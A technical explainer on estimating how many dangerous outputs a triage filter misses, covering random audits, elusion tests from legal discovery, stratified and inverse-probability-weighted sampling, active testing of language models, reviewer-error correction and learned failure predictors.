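| Clean checks | Danger rate still allowed | Misses still allowed | Recall could be as low as | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,940 | 3% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 294 | 21% | 66% |
| 2,400 | 0.125% | 123 | 39% | 37% |
| 7,100 | 0.04% | 41 | 66% | 5% |

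The developer needs to check about 7,100 randomly chosen rejected cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40 misses. A sample of n cases excludes any given miss with probability 1 − n/98,000 and excludes all 40 with probability of roughly (1 − n/98,000)^40, which falls to 5% when n is about 7,100. Checking one week of outputs this way would take the entire review budget for three and a half weeks.

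Random checks are much better at finding large blind spots. The 2,000 dangerous recipes from the earlier example would make up 2% of the rejected region, so 150 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations

The audit by Stamatis and colleagues used both a triage filter and a random sample. It covered Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental-health support. When a user mentions suicidal thoughts or self-harm, Ash can offer crisis resources in its reply, such as the number of the US crisis line. A separate classifier scans the user's messages and can display a banner with similar resources. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure if clinicians confirmed a risk of suicide or self-harm and neither the chatbot nor the banner gave the user crisis resources.

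The sample was 20,000 conversations drawn at random from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model served as the triage filter and judged each conversation four times for signs of risk. The costly test was a reading by two psychologists, with a third to settle disagreements. The psychologists read only conversations that the language model had flagged and the classifier had missed.

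| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags needed, out of four | 1 | 3 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Failures | 3 | 0 |

The team raised the threshold in December because the lower one had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing. All three failures involved self-harm. In one, the chatbot calmed a user who had felt an urge to self-harm, but it gave no crisis number. In another, it got the user to promise to contact someone but also gave no number.

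Stamatis and colleagues divide the three failures by all 800 flagged conversations and report a rate of 0.38%. More false alarms from the judge would increase the number of flagged conversations and lower this rate. The chatbot failed in three (3.8%) of the 80 conversations where psychologists confirmed a risk that the classifier had missed.

Neither percentage covers the 19,200 conversations that fell below the judge's thresholds. The researchers first looked just below the December threshold, using the 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged once or twice. None was a failure, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.94% on the failure rate. (The psychologists read only 276 September conversations, so the 318 must include some that the classifier had already caught.) This suggests that failures are rare among borderline conversations, but the judge's most confident misses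 would be among the conversations it never flagged.

To cover those as well, the team drew 600 conversations at random from all 20,000. Clinicians read them without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided, and found a risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six.

### Six out of six

The judge's measured recall was therefore 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54.1% to 100%. A judge with a true recall of 54.1% would still catch all six conversations with probability 0.541⁶, or 2.5%, which is the share that a standard two-sided interval leaves at each end. The other 594 conversations don't narrow the interval, because recall is measured only on conversations with a real risk.

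In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) calculate that catching 14 out of 14 randomly sampled positives would show a recall of at least 80%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. By the same bound, catching six out of six shows at least 61%. About 1% of Ash's conversations contained a risk, so finding 14 risky ones would take around 1,400 random readings. In the running example, it would take about 11,700.

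The sample also contained no failures, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the failure rate. At that rate, 20,000 conversations would contain about 100 failures, although the audit found only three.

Stamatis and colleagues also give a much lower estimate. They divide the three known failures by the judge's recall, which gives three if the recall is 100% and about 5.5 if it is 54.1%. This assumes that the judge detects failures as easily as other conversations with a risk. But failures may be harder for the judge to detect, because the classifier and the chatbot have already missed them, and the random sample contained no failures to test this on. For instance, one user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The classifier missed messages written only in the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave crisis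 resources. If the chatbot had missed the code too, the judge might also have missed it.

The researchers acknowledge that some kinds of miss may be too rare to show up in the sample. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it. Because the conversations are private, outsiders can't repeat the audit.

### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers use the same kind of check. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software picks out the documents that look relevant, and nobody reads most of the others. Lawyers read a random sample of the rejected documents to estimate what share of them are relevant, a figure they call *elusion*.

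Courts sometimes require these checks. In a 2023 dispute between two companies, Deal Genius and O2COOL, Deal Genius was ordered to run an elusion test on documents that O2COOL's search queries had not matched, according to a ruling published by FindLaw. The law firm Sidley reports that the official handling the dispute called such tests "a standard quality assurance practice" and put the typical sample at 1,000 to 2,400 documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier ruling on the test, from 2018. Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software.

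The upper figure comes from a formula for estimating any percentage to within two points. The exact result is 2,399, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) remarks on the field's "odd fixation" with that number. A two-point margin is useless when misses are rare, since two percent of the rejected region in the running example is 1,960 outputs. If a sample of 2,399 contains no misses, the rule of three gives a tighter upper bound of about 123 misses in the region.

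Low elusion can also be misleading. In the running example, elusion is only 0.04% even though recall is just 67%. If the filter had picked its 2,000 outputs at random, recall would be 2%, but elusion would still be only 0.12%.

In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (2017), Dimm calculates how many rejected documents must be sampled, with no relevant ones found, to show that a filter has adequate recall. If the filter rejects almost everything, elusion (the share of rejected documents that are relevant) is roughly the prevalence multiplied by the share of relevant documents missed. The sample size must then be about 12 divided by the prevalence for a filter with less than 70% recall to have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In the running example, that is 10,000 checks, and the developer would have to know the prevalence to calculate this number.

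Dimm also found that good filters usually fail this test. By his formula, a filter with 90% recall passes only 29% of the time, because a sample this large will probably include one of its few misses. A filter needs about 94% recall to have an even chance of passing.

Lewis and colleagues say it is common to retrain the filter after a failed test and test again until a sample comes back clean, and they show why this is biased. If a bad filter has a 2.5% chance of passing one test and retraining doesn't improve it, it has a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. An AI developer who ran 1,000 checks every week would get a clean result in about two weeks out of three, even if the filter misses 40 cases a week. Reporting all the weeks together avoids this problem.

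Dimm instead fixes the rules for further sampling in advance. Lawyers start with 25 randomly chosen relevant documents. The filter passes if it found at least 24 of them and fails if it found 14 or fewer. If it found 15 to 23, the sample grows in stages up to 400. The limits at each stage keep the total chance of passing a filter with less than 70% recall to 2.5%. This can save lawyers a lot of reading, but it suits AI testing badly. Lewis and colleagues treat a prevalence of 1% to 3% as typical or even low for legal work, but at a prevalence of 0.12%, finding the first 25 dangerous outputs would take about 21,000 random reviews.

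Dimm recommends drawing the sample from all documents, including those the filter selected, because reviewers who see almost nothing relevant may start to dismiss borderline documents. One such dismissal can turn a failed test into a pass. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that if reviewers know or can guess the earlier decisions, no one can bound the resulting error. Stamatis and colleagues avoided both problems by sampling from the whole pool and concealing the earlier decisions. For a chatbot, sampling from the whole pool adds little work, because 98% of the sample would come from the rejected region anyway.

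### Splitting the rejected region

A simple random sample contains few cases of any rare kind. A developer can instead split the rejected cases into groups, called *strata*, and draw a random sample from each. The strata could be topics or ranges of the filter's score.

In the earlier example, the filter rejects 500 medicine advice outputs a week, of which 50 are dangerous. If the developer spreads 1,000 checks over the whole rejected region, only about five will fall on medicine advice, with a 60% chance of finding none of the 50. Thirty checks drawn only from medicine advice have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

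Splitting the rejected cases doesn't improve the overall ceiling if the developer tests every stratum at the same rate and finds nothing. The ceiling is still 0.3% after 1,000 clean checks. The ceilings for individual strata are much higher. With ten strata of 100 clean checks each, any one could still have a danger rate of 3%. The gain comes from testing the more worrying strata more heavily, but the developer must then weight the results before combining them.

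Facebook used score ranges in this way to estimate how much violating content remained after its classifiers had removed the obvious cases (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021, *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*). For some policies, the violation rate was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Facebook could label about 1,000 items a day for each policy, and on many days it found no violations. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 30,000 items would contain 0.3 violations on average. Facebook therefore reported the top of a 95% interval as an upper bound for these policies.

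The simpler of its two methods divided the scores into five to ten ranges, estimated the violation rate in each and weighted the estimates by how much content each range held. To avoid treating a range with no known violations as perfectly safe, the method added the same fraction of an imaginary violation and an imaginary harmless item to each range. Facebook's previous method, bootstrapping, measured uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the labels. If the labels contained no violations, neither did any resample, so the upper bound on the violation rate was zero.

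In simulations of a policy with a true rate of 3 violations in 10,000, the new bounds were too low about as rarely as intended with more than 20,000 labels. For a policy with 26 violations in 10,000, the methods needed about 50,000 labels, and 30,000 were too few. Facebook's current system may be different. The labelling budget was also far larger than in the running example, where 30,000 reviews would take 15 weeks.

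Facebook had already removed many of the violations with the highest scores, so the violation rate in the remaining content often dropped at the very top of the score range. Torabi and colleagues therefore did not assume that higher scores meant more violations.

### When a clean check expires

A random sample of rejected outputs that contains no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate only for the pool it came from. That limit no longer applies once the developer releases a new version of the chatbot or users start asking for different things. It also stops applying when the filter is retrained, because retraining changes which outputs the filter rejects.

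Facebook faced this problem when deciding how many days of labels to combine. More days gave a larger sample but smoothed out sudden rises in violations, which usually meant someone had found a weakness to exploit. Its experts considered 30 days the longest period over which a major change would still show.

Suppose the chatbot's developer checks 100 random rejected outputs a week and finds nothing dangerous for 30 weeks. The 3,000 clean checks put a ceiling of 0.1% on the danger rate, provided that the rate stayed the same. If a new version came out last week, only the last 100 checks apply to it, and the ceiling rises to 3%, or 2,940 misses a week. Collecting 7,100 checks at this pace would take 71 weeks, and the developer would probably replace the model before then.

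Small weekly samples can still catch a large new failure quickly. If the 2,000 dangerous recipes appeared this week, 100 random checks would have an 87% chance of including at least one, whereas a much larger audit completed last month could not have included any.

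## Unequal sampling with known probabilities

Uniform random checks cover the whole rejected region, but nearly all of them select harmless outputs. A developer can test mostly suspicious outputs and still estimate prevalence by selecting outputs at random with unequal probabilities. Suspicious outputs get a high probability of review and ordinary ones a low probability, and the developer records the probability for every output. Survey statisticians have used designs like this since the 1940s.

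### Inverse-probability weighting

If reviewers read a random one in a hundred outputs of some kind, each output they read represents about 100, so a dangerous one counts as 100. *Inverse-probability weighting* extends this reasoning to every tested case, counting each as one divided by its *inclusion probability*, which is its known chance of being tested.

Number the cases from 1 to N, and let yᵢ be 1 if case i is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. Let πᵢ be its inclusion probability, and let Iᵢ be 1 if the case gets the costly test and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated number of dangerous cases is

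T̂ = Σ Iᵢyᵢ/πᵢ

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. The developer can calculate it without the missing verdicts, because Iᵢ is zero for every untested case.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the developer might have drawn equals the true number. To see why, note that Iᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its average is πᵢ. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the average of T̂ is

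Σ πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = Σ yᵢ

which is the number of dangerous cases. Dividing by N gives the prevalence. The proof assumes nothing about the filter's accuracy. A bad filter makes the estimate noisier, but the average stays correct.

The proof requires every inclusion probability to be above zero, which is the overlap condition. A strict threshold gives every rejected output a probability of zero, so the sum omits them all and the estimate is just the 80 dangerous outputs that reviewers found.

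### An unbiased estimate that is usually too low

Suppose reviewers in the running example read all 2,000 high-scoring outputs, and each of the other 98,000 has a 1% chance of review, which adds about 980 reviews. Each of the 80 dangerous high scorers counts once, and any of the 40 misses that reviewers read counts as 100.

On average, reviewers read 0.4 of the 40 misses, so the estimate averages 80 + 0.4 × 100, or 120, which is the true number. Its standard deviation is 100 × √(40 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 63. But no single week can produce an estimate of 120. Reviewers find none of the misses 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), and the estimate is then 80. They find one miss 27% of the time, for an estimate of 180, and two or more 6% of the time, for an estimate of at least 280.

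The estimate is therefore too low two times in three. It is still unbiased, because a few large overestimates balance many smaller underestimates. A developer who looks at only one week's figure will usually see one that is too reassuring.

The usual formula for the standard error doesn't show this problem. It adds up terms for the dangerous outputs in the sample, and outputs with an inclusion probability of 1 contribute nothing. When reviewers find no misses, the formula gives an error of zero, so the developer would report 80 ± 0. The rule of three gives a more realistic range. After 980 clean checks, its upper bound is still about 300 misses, so the total could be as high as 380.

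If the chatbot and the filter stay the same, averaging over ten weeks reduces the standard deviation to 20 and the chance of never finding a miss to about 2%. The developer has to keep the rare weeks with an estimate of 280, because discarding them as errors would bring the bias back.

Comparisons between systems can go wrong in the same way. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, shows that when old data are used to choose between two decision rules, weighted estimates can favour the worse rule more often than not. Suppose a second chatbot produces 100 dangerous outputs a week, all with high scores, so its estimate is always 100. The first produces 120, but its estimate is 80 two times in three, so a developer who compares one week's estimates will usually pick the more dangerous chatbot.

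### How to divide the reviews

The design above uses about 2,980 reviews. A developer who cared only about prevalence would divide them differently. *Neyman allocation*, which takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, splits the pool into groups and gives each group a number of tests proportional to

N × σ

where N is the size of the group and σ is the standard deviation of the labels within it. For yes-or-no labels, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's danger rate. This gives the most precise estimate possible for a fixed set of groups and a fixed number of tests that cost the same.

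In the running example, N × σ is about 392 for the high scorers and 1,980 for the rejected region. The rejected region is so large that it should get about five-sixths of the reviews, despite its low danger rate.

| How the developer uses 2,980 reviews | Dangerous outputs found, on average | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All high scorers and 1% of the rest | 80 | 63 |
| The same chance for every output | 4 | 62 |
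| Neyman allocation | 21 | 42 |

Reading every high-scoring output gives an estimate about as precise as a uniform random sample of the same size, and it finds twenty times as many dangerous outputs. Neyman allocation cuts the error by a third but leaves about 60 dangerous high-scoring outputs unread each week, which few developers would accept.

It is better to keep reading all the high scorers and vary the sampling probability within the rejected region. Suppose 30 of the 40 misses are among the 8,000 outputs just below the threshold. If reviewers read 4% of those and 0.7% of the remaining 90,000, they do about 950 reviews instead of 980. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 63 to 46, and the chance that the estimate is exactly 80 falls from 67% to 27%. The developer has to guess where the misses are, but a wrong guess only makes the estimate less precise and doesn't bias it.

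### Weights for cases picked one at a time

In active learning, the developer often picks cases one at a time, without repeats, and uses each verdict to decide what to test next. The selection probabilities change after every pick, so the developer can't list the inclusion probabilities in advance. The developer does know, for each case picked, how likely the rule was to pick it at that step.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights from those probabilities to estimate a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, over a whole pool. The usual practice is to average the loss over only the tested cases, which overstates the pool's average loss because active learning picks hard cases. They found that only two of the 15 most-cited papers building on one influential 2017 method for image data mentioned this bias, and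 neither corrected it.

Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, multiplies the loss on the m-th tested case by

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of tests and q is the probability with which the rule picked that case. At that point N − m + 1 cases are untested, so a uniform draw would have q = 1/(N − m + 1) and a weight of exactly 1. With 100,000 outputs and 2,000 tests, a first pick that was 50 times as likely as under a uniform draw gets a weight of 0.04, and one that was a tenth as likely gets 9.8. The weights average 1 at every position in the sequence, and they all equal 1 if the developer tests the whole pool.

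Many selection rules always take the highest-ranked case, which violates overlap because the other cases have no chance of being selected. To restore overlap, Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the rankings into selection probabilities or choosing a small share of cases at random.

### When correcting the bias makes training worse

The same weights can also be used in training to make the training data resemble the whole pool. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, this improved a linear regression but slightly worsened the test loss and accuracy of a neural network that classified handwritten digits, even though the weights removed the selection bias as intended. Variations on the experiment showed similar or no effects.

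Their explanation is that two errors partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training cases better than new ones, so its training loss looks too low. Active learning picks unusually hard cases, which pushes the training loss up. Removing the second error leaves the first uncorrected. The linear regression could hardly overfit, so its selection bias was much larger than its overfitting error, and removing the selection bias helped. For the network on handwritten digits, the two errors were similar in size and mostly cancelled.

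The network had only about 80,000 parameters, so a triage filter built on a language model may behave differently. Farquhar and colleagues' rules of thumb also conflict here. They expect correction to matter more when one kind of case is rare, as dangerous cases are, and less when the model overfits. A developer could train the filter with and without weights and compare the results on held-out cases. That comparison also needs weights, because overfitting to the training data no longer offsets selection bias during testing.

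### Active testing of language models

*Active testing* uses unequal sampling to evaluate a finished model rather than train it. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the compute it requires for language models. Earlier versions retrained a surrogate, a low-compute model that predicts the verdict of the costly test, after each new label. Their surrogate was instead a language model given a few labelled examples in its prompt and left unchanged from then on. They picked test inputs with probability proportional to the loss the surrogate predicted, and used LURE weights to estimate the target model's average loss.

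They tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising hate speech. With budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error was 32% compared with uniform sampling, which would need about 50% more labels to match it. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked well when the target was the 70-billion-parameter model. In one variant, the surrogate chose the inputs without any predictions from the target. That could matter for AI safety, where running the target is often the main expense.

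Active testing gave poor estimates in one setting, when the larger Llama model served as its own surrogate on film reviews. The researchers found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest target-model loss had the wrong label, as did 67% of the 136 with the highest loss. Once they removed those 136 reviews, the problem disappeared.

A likely explanation is that the surrogate and the target both confidently gave the right answer on these reviews. The surrogate predicted almost no loss, so these reviews were unlikely to be selected. When one was selected, its wrong label made the loss look huge, and its large weight multiplied that loss. The smaller surrogate did not cause this problem on the same task. The disagreement among OpenAI's clinicians suggests that safety verdicts are probably less reliable than film-review labels, so the same failure could easily occur in a triage loop.

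Hate speech made up 11% of the researchers' dataset, about 90 times the share of dangerous outputs in the running example, so the error reductions may not carry over. Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. But when a sample contains no misses, this method has the same flaw as Facebook's old bootstrap.

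### Neyman allocation without the labels

LURE can also fail when a model writes out full answers instead of choosing a category. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted it to such tasks in two ways, and neither did better than uniform sampling. They attribute this to the weights on individual questions. If the surrogate is confident about a question that the target gets wrong, that question has a low chance of selection and a large weight. A few such questions can dominate the estimate.

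Their alternative gives every question in a group the same weight. A small surrogate answers each question ten times. The researchers measure how much the answers differ in meaning, which they call semantic entropy, and sort the questions into five groups. One group contains the questions that got the same answer every time, and the others run from mild to strong disagreement. True Neyman allocation would need the spread of the target's errors in each group, which nobody knows before testing. The researchers replace σ with

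√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75

where p is the average share of a question's ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the added 0.75 keeps the odds fairly even. A question in the most uncertain group is at most about 1.7 times as likely to be tested as one in the most certain group.

With 70 labels, the method reduced mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels for the same precision. For GPT-5.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 under uniform sampling. The gains are modest, but the method can't go badly wrong the way LURE can, because no question gets an enormous weight. All the tasks had answers a program could check. Liu and colleagues say open-ended tasks remain difficult, and judging whether a reply is dangerous is usually an open-ended task.

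### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has used unequal sampling on live content for more than a year, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). All five authors work for Pinterest, which keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check the results.

The system estimates what share of each day's views went to content that broke a given policy. Every item gets a sampling weight

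w = Cᵛ(sᵞ + ε)

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models and ε is a small positive number. The exponents v and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the odds, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. An item's chance of selection on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Because ε is above zero, even an item with a score of zero can come up. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

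A language model then labels the sampled items, and Y is 1 if an item breaks the policy. The estimated prevalence is

Σ(CY/p) / Σ(C/p)

with both sums over the sampled items. The top estimates the number of views of violating content and the bottom estimates all views. Dividing by p cancels the preference for risky items.

Across three policies, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size that ignored the risk score. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy. The chatbot developer in the running example has 2,000 reviews a week, so it cannot match Pinterest's precision unless, like Pinterest, it has a language model do most of the reviewing.

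Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the policy. When they made the risk score much worse at distinguishing violations from other items, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the confidence intervals became 63% wider. A stale filter therefore makes this kind of estimate less precise without biasing it. The degraded score still tended to rank violations higher, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when a whole kind of violation scores near zero.

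### Effective sample size

Unequal weights can make a large sample behave like a small one. Pinterest tracks this with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, which gives the effective sample size as

(Σa)² / Σa²

where a is the weight of each tested case. If all the weights are equal, this is just the number of tests. In the running example, 2,000 outputs have a weight of 1 and 980 have a weight of 100, so the effective sample size is about 1,020 instead of 2,980.

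Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, define effective sample size as the number of uniformly chosen cases that would give an equally precise estimate. By that definition, the same 2,980 reviews have an effective sample size of about 2,940. Kish's formula gives a much lower number because it uses only the weights and doesn't account for how much danger is among the cases the filter scored highly.

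Kish's effective sample size can also miss a real loss of precision. In Pinterest's simulation, it barely changed while the intervals grew by 63%, because the loss came from finding fewer violations, so the company also tracks the number of violations in each sample. Kish's formula is more useful as a warning against overly steep sampling odds. Raising γ from 1 to 4 increased the share of violations in the simulated sample from 1.9% to 20%, but a handful of items with very large weights then determined each estimate. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the actual sample size, and the interval became 2.9 times as wide.

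### Errors in the costly test

Weighting corrects for which cases got tested, but it also multiplies any wrong verdicts. Suppose the expert reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of safe outputs dangerous. Of the 980 low-scoring outputs they read each week, they will mislabel about one on average, and the weighting counts it as 100. The estimate then averages about 220 instead of 120.

Let r be the reviewers' recall, the share of dangerous cases they recognise, and let f be their false-positive rate, the share of safe cases they call dangerous. If the true prevalence is θ, the measured prevalence is

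rθ + f(1 − θ)

In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true prevalence θ is 0.1%, the false-positive rate f is also 0.1%, and recall r is 90%. The measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure, and about half of the apparent positives are false. Missed violations alone would have lowered the estimate by only a tenth. When violations are rare, a tiny false-positive rate biases the estimate more than a substantial loss of recall.

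Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language models that grade other models, with r and f estimated from a calibration set with known true labels. For the example above, the formula gives (0.19% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, the correct rate.

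Measuring f precisely enough is difficult. Suppose experts carefully check 10,000 safe cases and find that the reviewers wrongly flagged 10. The best estimate of f is 0.1%, but a 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected prevalence could be anywhere from below 0.01% to 0.16%, even if the developer knew r and the measured prevalence exactly. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction only when f is at least about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between the language model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect.

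The correction is also unreliable when the grader is barely better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that r − f is then close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every small error. The correction can also fail when the grader finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that handle transactions, using a language model judge that had a recall of about 20% and reported no defects on one dataset. Dividing zero by 0.2 still gives zero, so the corrected estimate is zero even though true prevalence could be almost anything.

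Reviewers may also make different mistakes on different kinds of output. If they are most accurate on obvious cases, a calibration set full of obvious cases will overstate their accuracy. Pinterest therefore draws its validation cases from the same random sample as its estimates and weights them the same way. A calibration from one chatbot version works for the next only if the reviewers' error rates stay the same.

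For a developer with few reviews, a second opinion on every heavily weighted positive is probably the best protection. In the running example, this would mean re-reading one or two outputs a week. The developer should do this every week, because checking only when the estimate jumps would remove errors that raise the estimate and leave those that lower it. Re-reading positives can't recover dangerous outputs that the first reviewer marked safe.

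### Setting the floor

An inclusion probability only slightly above zero meets the proof's requirement but can be useless in practice. Suppose the chatbot developer gives each output a chance of review proportional to its score plus ε, where ε is one millionth, and the scores of all 100,000 outputs add up to 120. The 2,000 dangerous recipes from the earlier example score practically zero, so each has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of review. Reviewers have about a 3% chance of reading at least one of them in a week, and if they did read one, it would count as 60,000 recipes in the estimate.

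If ε is 0.0001 instead, each recipe has at least a 0.15% chance of review. Reviewers then have a 95% chance of reading at least one of the recipes within a week, and each one they read would count as about 650 recipes. This floor uses about 150 of the 2,000 weekly reviews.

The developer can set the floor based on the smallest failure the sample should catch. If a kind of failure produces G dangerous outputs in a week, a floor of 3/G gives roughly a 95% chance of testing at least one of them. For a failure that produces 500 dangerous outputs, that floor is 0.6%, or about 600 reviews. The 40 misses would need a floor of 7.5%, which is unrealistic.

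Li and colleagues suggest mixing the filter's odds with uniform ones:

(1 − ρ) × filter's odds + ρ × uniform odds

With 2,000 reviews for 100,000 outputs, the uniform probability is 2%. If ρ, the uniform share of the mixture, is 0.1, every output has at least a 0.2% chance of review, so no weight exceeds 500. Li and colleagues choose ρ by estimating which mixture would give the smallest error, and lean towards uniform sampling when they distrust that estimate. In large samples, if the error estimates are accurate, the best mixture gives results at least as precise as either the original probabilities or uniform sampling.

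They tested this on an opinion survey in which a model predicted whether people approved of a presidential candidate. They deliberately trained the model on little data, so its uncertainty estimates were poor. Sampling the people with the most uncertain predictions gave noisier estimates than uniform sampling, and the mixture gave less noisy estimates than either. Their estimator also uses the model's predictions for people they didn't survey. The survey asked about a common opinion. A model's errors are much harder to estimate when it has seen very few dangerous cases, so an AI developer should probably choose a higher floor than the formula suggests.

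### Why to log the probabilities

The developer should save each output's inclusion probability when drawing the sample, because reconstructing it later can bias the estimate. If the true probability was 1% but the developer later estimates 0.8%, each miss counts as 125 instead of 100. The error grows with several selection stages, because their probabilities multiply. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018), a paper on evaluating decision rules from old data, gives an example in which underestimating the probability by a fraction δ at each of H steps inflates the result by a factor of (1 − δ)⁻ᴴ. With three screening stages and a 10% underestimate at each, the weighted count would be 37% too high.

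Logging matters even more when the filter retrains on its own verdicts, because the odds of selection then depend on earlier results. *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (2017) shows the problem with a simple rule that keeps sampling an option until it first fails. If the option succeeds half the time, the success rate in the data averages only 31% (1 − ln 2). Likewise, if a triage filter stops selecting a kind of output after its first safe verdict, and half of those outputs are dangerous, the recorded danger rate will average 31%.

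Weighting by the logged probabilities prevents this bias, as long as the filter lowers the probability of testing after a safe verdict but never to zero. The earlier proof still holds at each step because the developer knows the current probabilities, regardless of how past results shaped them. The filter can therefore change every week without biasing the estimate, provided the developer records the probabilities used each week.

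Recording inclusion probabilities takes little storage. Pinterest's software gives each item a random key that tends to be smaller for items with larger weights, and keeps the items with the smallest keys. The company saves the weights and the cut-off key so it can calculate each item's approximate inclusion probability. A chatbot developer would also need to save the filter's version and scores.

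Some outputs reach reviewers outside the random draw, for instance because a user complained, so they have no known inclusion probability. If the complaint arrives before the draw, the developer can remove the output from the pool, review it and count it once. Weighting it like an output drawn with a probability of 1 in 100 would count one dangerous reply as a hundred.

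## Learned failure predictors for rare events

A filter can't learn to give dangerous cases higher scores without examples of danger, and some systems fail so rarely that there are almost none. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, faced this problem at DeepMind with simulated humanoid robots that had learned to stand. After about 300,000 training episodes, the typical robot fell once in 110,000 attempts. In 300,000 random tests, the researchers would have expected about three falls, which is far too few to train a filter, and they would have had a 7% chance of seeing none.

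### Learning from weaker agents

An agent fails much more often during training than afterwards. Uesato and colleagues used the log of training episodes, which recorded whether the agent failed, to train a neural network. The network predicted failure from the starting conditions, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure had added to the agent's actions. They left out the start of training, when agents fail constantly, and kept the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for a simulated racing car.

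In the triage loop's terms, a case is a scenario, the costly test is a full run and the filter is the predictor. For the humanoid, a scenario is a starting pose, and the humanoid fails if its head drops below 70 centimetres. For the car, a scenario is a track shape, and the car fails if it hits a wall.

The method uses only the order of the poses' scores and the ratios between them, so the predictor's estimates don't have to match the finished agent's failure rate. If the weaker agents fall 1,000 times as often from every pose, the estimates may be 1,000 times too high, but the order and the ratios are still correct, and there are 1,000 times as many falls to train the predictor on.

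Every training episode had a recorded outcome, so these data also lack the selection bias of a triage loop. A predictor trained on a triage loop's verdicts about an earlier chatbot would inherit the old filter's blind spots.

### Searching for one failure

To find a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with a new draw until the agent failed. They drew new candidates each time because the predictor might be wrong about the scenario it rated riskiest. For each task, the table gives the median across five agents of the number of episodes needed to find a failure.

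| | Random testing | Replaying old failures | Testing the highest predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | No failure found | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

For the median agent, searching with the predictor took 198 times fewer episodes to find a failure than random testing in driving, and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. The speedup was smaller because training the predictor took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. With training time included, the search was 27 times faster in driving and 61 times faster with the humanoid, for which random testing would have taken about three days.

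Replaying old failures means rerunning the agent from the starting conditions that caused failures during training, most recent first. This is easy to set up and usually helped with the humanoid. But one of the five humanoid agents no longer fell from any of the poses where it had failed in training, and still fell from others. Replay would never have found those falls, so the researchers had to go back to random testing for that agent. The driving agents had trained on sharper turns than the test tracks contained, so fewer than 20 of their old failures were on tracks that could occur in the test. Rerunning those tracks produced no new failures.

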